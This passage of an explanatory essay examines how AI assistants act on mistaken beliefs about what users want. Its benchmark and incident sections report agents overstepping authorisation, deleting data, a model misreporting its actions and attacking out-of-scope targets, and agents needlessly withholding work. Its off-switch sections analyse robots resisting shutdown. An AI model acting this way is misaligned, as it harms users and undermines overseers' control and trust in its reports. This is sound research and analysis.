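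Most of the rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4 to 39% improved on the instructions they would replace, depending on the model and task. A correction like Smith and Winkler's estimated the size of an improvement well. With 16 questions, it reduced the average error in the winners' estimated advantage over the other candidates from 5.0 points to at most 0.6. But Hu and Tang found that none of the more cautious rules they tested for accepting a rewrite reliably beat the simple one over whole runs. Their models estimated their own accuracy rather than what users wanted, but an assistant that ranks plans by a noisy estimate of their value to the user faces the same problem.

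A system can choose badly even when its estimates are accurate on average. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that the scores from a model used to judge answers can agree well with the answers' true quality across a whole dataset because the model recognises which requests are easy. But to choose among several answers to one request, it has to tell those answers apart. In one illustration, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but a judge that gives all four the top score picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average.

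Random errors partly cancel out across plans, but an error in the assistant's belief does not. With the example model's belief, the assistant overestimates each plan's payoff by 0.029 times the difference between the plan's payoffs under A and B. The plans it overestimates most are those that do the most damage to people with intent B.

The example model will accept up to 999 units of harm to a user with intent B in return for one unit of benefit to a user with intent A. With the true probabilities, it would accept only 32. Suppose a faster way of clearing the folder raises the plan's value by 0.01 under A but lowers it by 5 under B. The assistant scores this as an improvement of 0.005, but it actually lowers the plan's expected value by 0.14. The more plans the assistant considers, the more of these mis-scored changes it is likely to find.

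### Wants missing from the objective

In the extreme case, the objective entirely omits something the person wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that optimises an objective including only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

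They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so it would not have settled.

Acting on a mistaken belief about what a user wants can help at first and then do harm. Suppose old reports fill 80 GB of a 100 GB disk, and the user wants both free space and records, with diminishing returns from each. Let the disk's value to the user be √(free space) + √(space used by reports), with both measured in GB. The value is 13.4 at the start, 14.1 when half the disk is free, and 10 if the assistant deletes every report. An assistant whose only objective is free space therefore helps the user until half the disk is free, and each deletion after that does harm. Once more than 80 GB is free,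 the user is worse off than at the start.

Giving the missing want a small weight hardly changes the result. If the assistant gives records one thirtieth of their true weight, it keeps about 0.1 GB of reports, and the disk is worth 10.3 to the user. The example model's error about intent B is also a factor of thirty.

The loss on the disk is limited because the assistant can at most delete all the reports. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds in which at least one attribute missing from the robot's objective can fall much further. In these worlds, a robot with any incomplete objective eventually pushes the value to the person below any given level. The theorem also requires, roughly, that every sufficiently extreme change to the world be either impossible or undesirable. This holds if each attribute matters less to the person, relative to the resources it takes, the more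 of it they have.

One example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The system optimises only the first two. Its total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose, and the total value always ends up lower than it started.

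These theorems describe what happens when a robot pursues a fixed objective as far as possible. They do not give the point at which a real system would start to do harm, and an assistant that does one small job and stops may never reach it. The theorems also apply only when the wants compete with each other. If the final reports took up no space, an assistant trying to free space would gain nothing by deleting them, although it would have no reason to protect them either.

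Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every missing attribute unchanged, so any progress on its objective is a real gain for the person. This is hard to do when nobody has listed the missing attributes, and it can rule out anything useful. In the full-disk example, the assistant could not delete any reports.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the work proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can make steady progress by always naming the wants that matter most at that moment, provided the robot sacrifices wants missing from the objective only as much as the objective requires and doesn't change things too quickly between revisions. The disk's owner would ask for more space and withdraw the request when half the disk was free. Revision can't help if the robot may sacrifice a missing want for almost no benefit,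 because the person's only safe option is to switch it off immediately.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Another approach accepts that the estimates will be wrong and limits how strongly the system acts on them. Jessica Taylor proposed this while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by estimated value, then picks at random from the top tenth or some other fraction.

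No action can become more than 1/t times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of an action, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) a cost that the estimates miss, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/t) Σ D(a) c(a)

for any cost that is never negative. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth therefore has an expected hidden cost of at most ten times that of the people it is based on, and the designers don't need to know what the cost is. Taylor also proves that no other method can do better within such a limit. A method that made one action more than ten times as likely would exceed the limit if all the hidden cost came from that action.

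Suppose 10% of human assistants who receive the deletion request immediately delete everything and 90% ask a question. The example model ranks deletion first, so the quantilizer fills its top fraction with deletions before it includes any questions.

| Fraction t | Share of requests in which it deletes at once | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 10% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.23 |
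| 0.25 | 40% | −0.33 |
| 0.1 or less | 100% | −2.03 |

The hidden cost is the 2.93 by which the model overestimates deletion. People delete in a tenth of cases and the 0.1-quantilizer always does, so its expected cost is ten times theirs, the most the bound allows. Any quantilizer with a t above 0.1 does better than the maximiser, but none does better than copying people, because the model ranks the worse action first. Quantilizing improves on imitation only when the model's ranking is mostly right.

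The guarantee also depends on the direction of the errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the estimates may be far too high but can't be far too low. In the opposite case, the best guarantee comes from either copying people or optimising fully. When the errors have no limit in either direction, only copying people is safe. People's actions might then include large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer could select the harms without the benefits.

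Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the system's objective was a poor substitute for the real one. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its objective rewarded leaning forwards. With a standard learning algorithm, the robot leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the higher-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the real objective than full optimisation in all three tasks.

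The quantilizers did not consistently do better than imitating people. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than imitation. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, and Carey notes that even there it did not strictly cover the quantilizers, because they had only samples of human behaviour and learned from them imperfectly.

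Quantilizing limits risk to ten times that of the base distribution, which isn't enough if the base is already too risky. For example, it would offer almost no protection if developers used as the base a tuned assistant that deletes everything 999 times in 1,000. A base that very accurately predicts one particular person may also put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving almost nothing else to choose.

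The cap applies to good actions too. If one person in a million would find an excellent solution, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts. A lower t allows more ambitious results, but it raises the limit on hidden harm by the same factor.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an assistant quantilizes each of ten steps separately with t at 0.1, a given sequence of actions can be up to ten billion times as likely as it would be among people. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over them.

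It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern language model. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training one an open problem. A rough substitute is to sample several plans from a model that imitates people and take the one with the highest estimated value. With ten samples, no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single sample, so the limit on hidden costs is the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. Given the deletion request, such an assistant would delete everything at once 65% of the time, the chance that at least one of its ten samples does so.

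## How often AI agents act beyond what users wanted

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. If it misjudges the limits of a request, it can do damage before the user has seen anything. In 2026 researchers published several tests that measure how often agents do something the user did not authorise when given ordinary requests with some limits unstated. The results depend heavily on who decides what the user authorised.

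### Inferring the limits of a request

One task in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the deletion request. A user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running on Sonnet 4.6.

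The benchmark has 500 scenarios. Its designers decided what each user had authorised, drawing on security standards and reported incidents. They simulated a cautious agent and an overeager one in each scenario, and kept the scenario only if the overeager agent broke limits that the cautious one respected. Every scenario therefore gives agents an opportunity to overstep, so the results do not show how often they overstep in everyday work.

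The table gives the share of runs in which an agent overstepped, for three models that each ran in four agent programs.

| Program | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands stops to ask before continuing, while the other three programs let the model act more freely. Qu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to this difference. Sonnet 4.6 oversteps 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. It presumably knows the same things about users in every program, so a false belief about what they want can't easily explain the gap. But each program also gives the model its own instructions, which could affect what it infers users want.

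A fixed set of rules scored the runs, and a person then re-labelled 50 of them. The rules caught every violation the person found, but 24% of the runs they flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, where a rule could flag a run just because the record of the final folder was empty. Violations of this type were among the most common for most combinations of program and model, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

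Qu and colleagues also found that agents overstepped less often when the prompt stated the limits. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a section listing what the user consented to. Removing that section raised the share of scenarios in which Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped from 0% to 17.1%. For Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. A test that states the limits can therefore show whether an agent follows them, but not whether it would have worked them out itself.

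The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and on the main benchmark, where several other features also vary, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Results on the smaller set also varied with the random seed. Without the consent section, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios under one seed and 6.6% under another.

### When the request does not identify the target

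*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that varies what a request leaves out. It contains 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. Each task has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared live system. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same across a task's versions.

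Ji and colleagues wrote down in advance which objects the agent should change and which it should leave alone, and a program compared the system before and after each run. They tested three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) in five combinations with agent programs. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or did too much in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted at all. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues give the second range without mentioning that it leaves out runs in which the agent did not act, which makes overstepping look more common than it was.

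Most of the damage came from unclear targets. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. When the description fitted several candidates ("the old one"), only 8.6% were fully correct, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action did less harm, because agents could often work out what to do when the target was clear.

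When the agent did not act, a language model labelled the run as asking, refusing or stopping for some other reason. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85. The check did not cover the rules for scoring actions, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge may sometimes penalise a reasonable alternative.

### Tests based on real cases

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a benchmark based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The researchers built 286 tasks from these cases, in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task lists the actions that were treated as unauthorised in the original case. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing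 sensitive code.

The models were more recent than those in the coding tests: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three agent programs. Agents performed at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and program. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low).

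In matched tasks, agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions to overstep (17.6%). Developers who train agents mainly to resist attacks may therefore miss the more common problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each listed action had occurred. A person who labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with 97% of them. This shows that the judge can recognise the actions, but not that users would object to them. Zhang and colleagues rely on the original cases as evidence that users would object, but 242 of the 286 tasks are variations on those cases, not direct reconstructions. The benchmark also counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so an agent could overstep in other ways without affecting its score.

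### People disagree about what is authorised

In the tests so far, researchers set the limits on what agents were allowed to do or took them from their source cases. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students decided whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse in each of 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action.

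The three students were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the other seven. Each student agreed with the other two on about 74% to 80% of scenarios. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with the majority on 73.4%, close to the students' rates.

The students were also more permissive than the models about actions nobody had asked for. In one pair of scenarios, an agent could move a meeting to 3 PM. The user asks for this in the first version, but in the second only asks the agent to look for conflicts and report them. Across 12 such pairs, the models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. The share of students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 pairs most students still wanted the agent to act without being asked.

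Zhang and colleagues take a stricter view. In their example, a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. They count this as a violation even though the emails turn out to be promotions. Some of Pochampally's students might well have approved of the deletion. If people differ this much, the true answer to "did the user authorise this?" is a probability, as it is for intents A and B. Three students' judgements give only a rough estimate of that probability, and the students were judging for imaginary users, not for themselves.

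An agent can also match people's decisions without responding to the details that matter. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for a few words signaling risk or uncertainty. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail, such as whether a deletion was permanent.

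### Withholding authorised work

An agent that never acts without permission would never overstep, but it wouldn't be very useful. DelegationBench is the only one of these four tests that uses human judgments to measure needless caution. The models failed to act in 19.4% to 29.0% of the scenarios where most students wanted them to, and acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of the scenarios where most students did not want them to.

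GPT-5.6 Sol was the least likely to hold back needlessly. It did so in about 13 of the 69 scenarios where the students wanted action, but it acted in about 44 of the 80 where they did not. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite held back needlessly in about 20 scenarios and acted when the students did not want it to in about 16. Counting errors this way treats an unnecessary question and an unwanted permanent deletion as equally bad. In the deletion example, their values are 0.8 and −100, so asking a few extra questions would be well worth it to prevent one such loss.

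UnderSpecBench gives some indirect evidence of needless caution. Even when the request named the exact target, agents took no action in 17% to 48% of runs, depending on the model and program. Some of this caution was justified, because other parts of the request could still be vague. Pochampally's review of other work describes more direct evidence. In the SteerBench-Work benchmark, models that judged proposed actions held back authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. In the AgentBoundary benchmark, models often refused authorised actions that merely looked risky.

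### Three causes that look alike

An assistant that deletes the final reports may have misjudged what the user wants. It may also have judged correctly and deleted them anyway, for example because it always acts on the most likely intent. Or it may have decided to delete only the drafts, then run a command that also matched the final reports. The user loses the same files in each case, but a developer would have to fix a different problem. The table shows how these three assistants would ideally respond to some simple tests.

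| Test | Wrong belief | Right belief, not acted on | Poor execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the bare request | Deletes everything | Deletes everything | Deletes everything |
| Ask how likely the user is to want the finals | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Ask it to delete only the drafts | Keeps the finals | Keeps the finals | Deletes everything |

Real systems are harder to diagnose. The probability a model states may not be the one that guides its actions. An agent that knowingly ignores explicit limits would also fail the last test, and only its plan or commands could show that the failure was deliberate.

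DelegationBench comes closest to running all three tests. Pochampally compared how often models chose to ask for permission when judging a proposed action with how often they stopped to ask the user when carrying out the same 48 tasks with tools. All ten models asked less when acting. These are four of them:

| Model | Asks when judging | Asks when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
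| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

This pattern is consistent with an agent that correctly believes what the user wants but doesn't act on that belief. However, the two settings differed in several ways, so Pochampally's results don't show what caused the drop. When acting, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and nothing in the prompt mentioned permission. A model might not consider whether the user would object until someone raises the question.

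Poor execution explains little of the overstepping in these short tasks. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had made each tool call, estimated that 94% to 96% of the calls carried out the intended action. When Pochampally gave three models the correct decision, they carried it out in at least 99.4% of cases. When the models had to apply written rules themselves, they scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. Like the consent experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents*, this suggests that agents usually respect limits they have been told about.

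UnderSpecBench can also rule out some execution problems. It changes the wording but keeps the task the same, so the fall from 67.9% to 8.6% can't be due to the task becoming harder to carry out. Either of the other causes could still explain it. For example, if three branches fit the description equally well, an agent that knows this and deletes one at random will be wrong two times in three. Its belief would be correct, and its mistake would be deleting a branch without asking which one the user meant.

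An agent that weighs possible harm should act less often when a mistake would do more damage. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared live system. In AuthorizationBench, the rate of unauthorised actions was 20.8% when they caused no direct harm and 17.9% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the models Pochampally tested judged proposed actions, making an action irreversible lowered their rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points. Models may recognise the stakes when asked about them but give them little weight when they act. The tests used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

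General incompetence does not explain the overstepping in AuthorizationBench either. Agents performed an unauthorised action in 19.1% of runs where they completed the task and in about 20% of runs where they did not. But struggling with a task can lead an agent to exceed its authorisation. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which only had to find a target figure in its workspace, searched the user's home directory and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

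Another approach is to classify failures from a record of what the agent did. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsafe steps into five types: unauthorised actions, actions the system can't support, unfounded factual claims, skipped checks, and losing track of what has already happened. For example, booking a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison is an unauthorised action, while making a requested bank transfer without confirming the recipient is a skipped check. These types separate overstepping from several forms of poor execution, but an unauthorised action gets the same label whether or not the agent knew it was unauthorised.

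Models also find such classification difficult. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but only 46 when it had to find the faulty step and name its type. Some categories overlap. An agent that deletes every old report, for example, could fit two categories in *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one for agents that make false assumptions about details the user left out and one for agents that follow the wording too literally and ignore what the user obviously meant.

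The four tests of overstepping measured how often agents exceeded a chosen set of limits. None recorded the probabilities an agent gave to the possible intents before it acted, so the results can't show how much of the overstepping comes from the gap between p and q.

### Cases outside the benchmarks

In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, but its instructions did not confine it there. Qu and colleagues, citing a post by Jer Crane and press coverage, describe the task as a migration and note that the agent did not have to ask anyone to confirm the deletion. They also mention a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment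 task in 2025. These brief accounts do not establish what either agent thought its user wanted.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after finding a similar problem in internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

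Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Training a model not to hold back needlessly may therefore make it more likely to overstep. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong. None of these reports attributes the behaviour to a mistaken belief about users' goals.

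There is more direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. The model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope.

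The institute also found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. If this written reasoning reflects why the model acted, these runs are the clearest example of an agent exceeding limits it had correctly understood. The model could still have been wrong about whether anyone would mind. According to Eastern Eye, the institute noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation, which could have influenced some of its behaviour.

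## Asking, deferring and hedging when the belief may be wrong

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask, but it must first use the same belief that may be wrong to judge whether the answer is worth the user's time. For the deletion request, asking looks 0.099 worse than deleting under q but is 2.83 better under p.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose every user values getting exactly what they wanted at 1. Asking first is worth 0.8, so the question itself reduces the value by 0.2. Deleting at once is worth 1 − 101b, where b is the probability of intent B, and knowing the user's intent would raise that to 1. The answer is therefore worth 101b, which is 0.101 under q and 3.03 under p. The example model underestimates the probability of intent B by a factor of thirty, so it undervalues the answer by the same factor.

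The error is also hard to discover if the assistant never asks, because few users who lose their finals complain in the chat. Developers can detect it by having the assistant ask a randomly chosen 1 in 100 users, whatever it believes. Over 100,000 deletion requests, that gives 1,000 answers, enough to reveal the error. By the model's own estimate, those questions do 99 units of harm in total, slightly less than the harm to one user who loses the finals.

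### Assistance games

Researchers often study asking and deferring with assistance games, which are models of a person and a machine that share a goal only the person knows. In a well-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it observes what the person does or says. Asking a question is another action the machine can take, one that reduces the immediate reward but may improve later choices, so the designer needs no separate rule about when to ask.

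The person in such a game may also choose an action because it is informative. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner assumes people act as they would on their own, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this assumption can limit what the learner finds out. Suppose opening the folder is the only sensible first step for someone with intent B, but one of two equally good ones for someone with intent A. Even if people never make mistakes, seeing someone open the folder raises the probability of intent B only from 3% to 5.8%. A person who knew the assistant was watching could start by selecting the drafts, which only intent B would explain.

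Sharing a reward doesn't protect the person from a wrong belief, because the machine still maximises the reward as it estimates it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off.

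A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of the robot's other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from giving the person a veto is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, because the person can decide differently for each value of U and the robot can't. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. But the person's decision has to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would never be better than the robot's best other option.

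For the deletion request, U is 1 for a user with intent A and −100 for a user with intent B.

| | Under q | Under p |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Delete at once | 0.899 | −2.03 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from the veto | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The example model waits even though its belief is wrong. This is the main appeal of the off-switch game, in which any real doubt is enough to make the robot defer. But that is true only because waiting doesn't lower the user's utility. If each proposal lowered it by 0.2, the example model would delete immediately, while an assistant with the right belief would still wait.

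The result also assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. For the deletion request, suppose users wrongly approve or reject a proposal a fraction ε of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.999 − 1.099ε under q, so the example model stops waiting and deletes everything if it thinks ε is above 9%. Under p, waiting is worth 0.97 − 3.97ε, so an assistant with the right belief stops waiting only when ε is above 24%, and it then leaves the files alone.

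When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the person's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the normal distribution, and the noisy choice rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pair with it, are usually unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

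Designers need to limit how uncertain they make the robot. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. When it was more uncertain than that, it was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the user doesn't know everything

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, and its main example is about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has deletion code that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running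 the code in each.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is rational and the two share a goal.

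Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows. When the user knows only some of it, giving the user more information can, counterintuitively, make it optimal for the assistant to wait less often. They also note that their model, like the original, assumes feedback is free, and that earlier work showed that the original game's main results depend on this assumption.

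With a real assistant, how much a veto helps depends on what the user can see. Suppose the file assistant asks "Delete 40 files?" and half of the people with intent B don't realise that the files include the finals. Waiting for approval is then worth −0.53 on average, which is worse than doing nothing. It beats doing nothing only if at least 68% of those people notice. Listing the files and marking the finals would help more than asking the question alone.

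### When obedience beats inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers what the person wants and acts on that. The person repeatedly orders an action, and the robot either complies or does something else. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, and the second robot estimates the weights from the orders.

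If its model is correct, a robot that infers what a person wants and acts optimally on that inference does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The inferring robot can do better than the orders only by sometimes disobeying them, and as it learns more, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

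In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should lean towards including too many features rather than too few. For the file assistant, that means its model should include whether a report is final, even if few users seem to care.

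They also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. A robot that acts on the weights that make the person's orders most likely will follow the first order it receives unless no weights could make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused a noticeable share, its model probably lacks something, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models lacked features without making the others perform worse.

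The test would not find the error in the deletion example, because an order to delete the old reports makes sense for someone with intent A and the model could easily explain it. Obedience is also a weaker safeguard when orders are ambiguous. Each order in the simulations names a single action, but an assistant that literally obeys "delete the old reports" destroys the final reports of every user with intent B. Obeying a later order to stop is more useful, but a deletion may take less than a second, which leaves the user little time to give that order.

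### When a wrong model removes the reason to defer

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that ignores its off switch because of a programming error. A safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action is worth, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever the person communicates about θ.

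In 5% of all cases, the robot has the sign error and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the expected value, more than the person could gain in all the others. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot also values shutting down below carrying on. Carey goes through several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Force the robot to obey the switch | Works, unless the robot can avoid situations where the person could use the switch |
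| Give it a large reward for shutting down | Working robots shut down too, so the person gains nothing |
| Reward shutdown with whatever the robot expected to earn by continuing | Works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if it brings even a small benefit |

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence, so they don't cover this robot. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a sign error. An assistant that gives intent B a probability of zero has this problem. It is certain that deletion is worth 1, so it expects no gain from a veto and can explain a user's "no" only as a mistake.

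One reply is that the designer should have given the robot more hypotheses, including one that its reward function has the wrong sign. An order to shut down would then be evidence of an error. The results on extra features support this reply. Carey answers that no system can reason over every possible world and set of values, so designers will use shortcuts, which may contain errors. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify.

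Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss himself. Ordinary testing might well catch a sign error, but a missing intent is harder to catch because the assistant behaves correctly for the 97% of users who don't have that intent.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers because it is uncertain about a person's goals has a reason to defer only while the person can tell it something new about them. Once it has learned all it can, an order to stop no longer changes its estimates. It will then act on whatever it believes and resist correction, even if that belief is wrong.

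The arithmetic of the off-switch game supports his view. When b is small, the gain from a veto is 100b, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.001 as b falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their game, where the person's decision is the only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

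Defenders of the approach can reply that a system that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting. That is true if the right hypothesis was among those it considered and the data could distinguish it from the others. The first condition fails in Carey's example, and the second fails for the two models that interpret "clean this up" in opposite ways.

A better reply is that each new request brings something new to learn. Even if the file assistant has learned everything about its users as a group, and so believes p, it still gives this user a 3% chance of wanting the finals. It gains 0.97 from a veto on the thousandth request, just as it did on the first. Yudkowsky's argument has less force against a system that serves many people whose intents it can't know in advance than against one that models a single person well enough to predict their orders.

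No current assistant is close to having learned everything about its users, but an overconfident one behaves as though it had little left to learn. The example model already estimates the value of a veto at about a tenth of the correct figure.

### Recovering from a wrong belief

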